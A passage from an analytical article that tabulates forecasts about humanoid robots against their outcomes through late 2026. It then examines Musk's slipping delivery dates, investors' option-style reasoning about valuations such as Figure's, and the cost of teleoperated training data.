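| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Musk, September 2022: Tesla will be ready to take orders for Optimus in three to five years | Missed at three years; the five years end in September 2027 |
| State of AI, October 2024: investment in humanoids will trail off | Wrong; it roughly doubled in 2025 |
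| Musk, January 2025: deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Missed; now expected around the end of 2027 |
| Tesla, 2025: at least 5,000 Optimus robots that year | Missed; it had built a few hundred by late August and dropped the target |
| Brett Adcock of Figure, January 2025: 100,000 robots possible over four years | Open until early 2029 |
| Peggy Johnson of Agility, March 2025: Digit will work outside its fence that year | Missed; the version meant to do so is due in 2027 |
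| 1X, October 2025: first home deliveries of Neo in 2026 | None confirmed by 30 November |
| Zhou Jian of UBTech, late 2025: robots will pass 60 per cent of a worker's efficiency in 2026 | 60 per cent by August, and 80 in some settings, by UBTech's own figures |
| Huang, January 2026: robots will match human ability "this year" | Not shown, with less than a month left |
| Morgan Stanley, January 2026: 14,000 Chinese shipments in 2026 | Far too low |
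| Musk, November 2026: Optimus could do household chores in 12 to 18 months | Open until May 2028 |
| Brooks, 2018: no widely available dexterous robot hands before 2030 | Holding so far |
| Brooks, September 2025: no profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years | Open until after 2035 |

The optimists' mistakes are mostly about when a robot will be ready for customers, while the cautious forecasts that failed underestimated how fast investment and production would grow. State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, wrongly predicted that investment would dry up because companies couldn't find customers who needed the product. In reviewing that mistake, it still thinks it may have been right about the customers, but investors didn't wait for them. Even if humanoids disappoint at work, their makers may not run out of money soon.

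Zhou's is the best of the optimistic predictions because it gave a number and a year for a particular kind of work. Huang was also right that whole-body movement would improve first, but a statement such as "nearly here" can't be proved wrong because it has no date. Wang Xingxing's range of two to ten years for a breakthrough will also be hard to check for a long time.

Musk's forecasts give a rough estimate of how fast his delivery dates slip. In January 2025, the middle of the delivery period he promised was about 20 months away. On 21 October 2026, 21 months later, he put deliveries around the end of 2027 and told investors not to expect large sales that year, 易 reports. The date had slipped by about 15 months, or roughly five months for every seven that passed. At that rate, the remaining 14 months would take about four years, and deliveries would begin in late 2030.

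This method is crude because it rests on two statements by one person. Tesla has started production since the first statement, so later delays may well be shorter. But the method gives a reason to treat Musk's most recent dates as the earliest possible ones. He made the November forecast about household chores less than a month after telling investors about the robot's remaining faults. Brooks's forecasts have been more accurate so far, but it is easier to be right when predicting that something won't happen soon, because the prediction holds every year until the thing happens.

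### The investors' defence

Investors can back a humanoid company without believing it will probably succeed. State of AI describes their money as payment for an option, a stake worth a great deal if robots become general-purpose and little if they don't. If Figure's investors wanted an average return of 10 per cent a year, the company, which they valued at $39 billion, would have to be worth about $101 billion, on average, ten years later. A one-in-ten chance of it being worth $1 trillion would almost be enough, even if it were worth nothing otherwise.

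Assuming a trillion-dollar company is not absurd if robots could do a large share of the world's physical work. But Figure will probably have to issue more shares to pay for factories and data. If it doubled the number of shares, the early investors would own half as much, and the chance of success would have to be about one in five to justify the price. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is one in five or one in fifty.

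The companies' valuations also have to make sense together. If ten makers each had Figure's valuation and only one could become the trillion-dollar winner, investors would have to be almost certain that one of them would succeed within ten years. Only Figure and Unitree have valuations close to that level, so the combined total is not yet impossible to justify. It would look much less plausible if many of the companies now hoping to go public reached similar valuations.

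The argument also applies better to some investors than others. A venture fund can invest in thirty companies and make money if one succeeds, but a person who put their savings into Unitree at 1,100 yuan a share was paying 1,600 times profit for a single company. That is a good reason for regulators to be stricter about stock-market listings than about private investment, even if they believe in the technology.

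Early investment may also make success more likely by paying for the missing data. If an hour of teleoperated recording cost $60, including the operator and the robot, the $12 billion invested in less than a year, by Dealroom's count, would buy 200 million hours. That is about 23,000 years, or nearly a quarter of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap. Customers would never pay for the data in advance, and without it the robots might never become good enough to sell.

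Companies spend only part of their money on data, and much of what they record may overlap. If 150 companies each pay people to fold the same kinds of towel and don't share the recordings, the industry pays for much the same data 150 times. Physical Intelligence's tests suggest that the money would be better spent on more varied data. Li Chao's complaint that companies make near-identical robots therefore also applies to what companies teach the robots.
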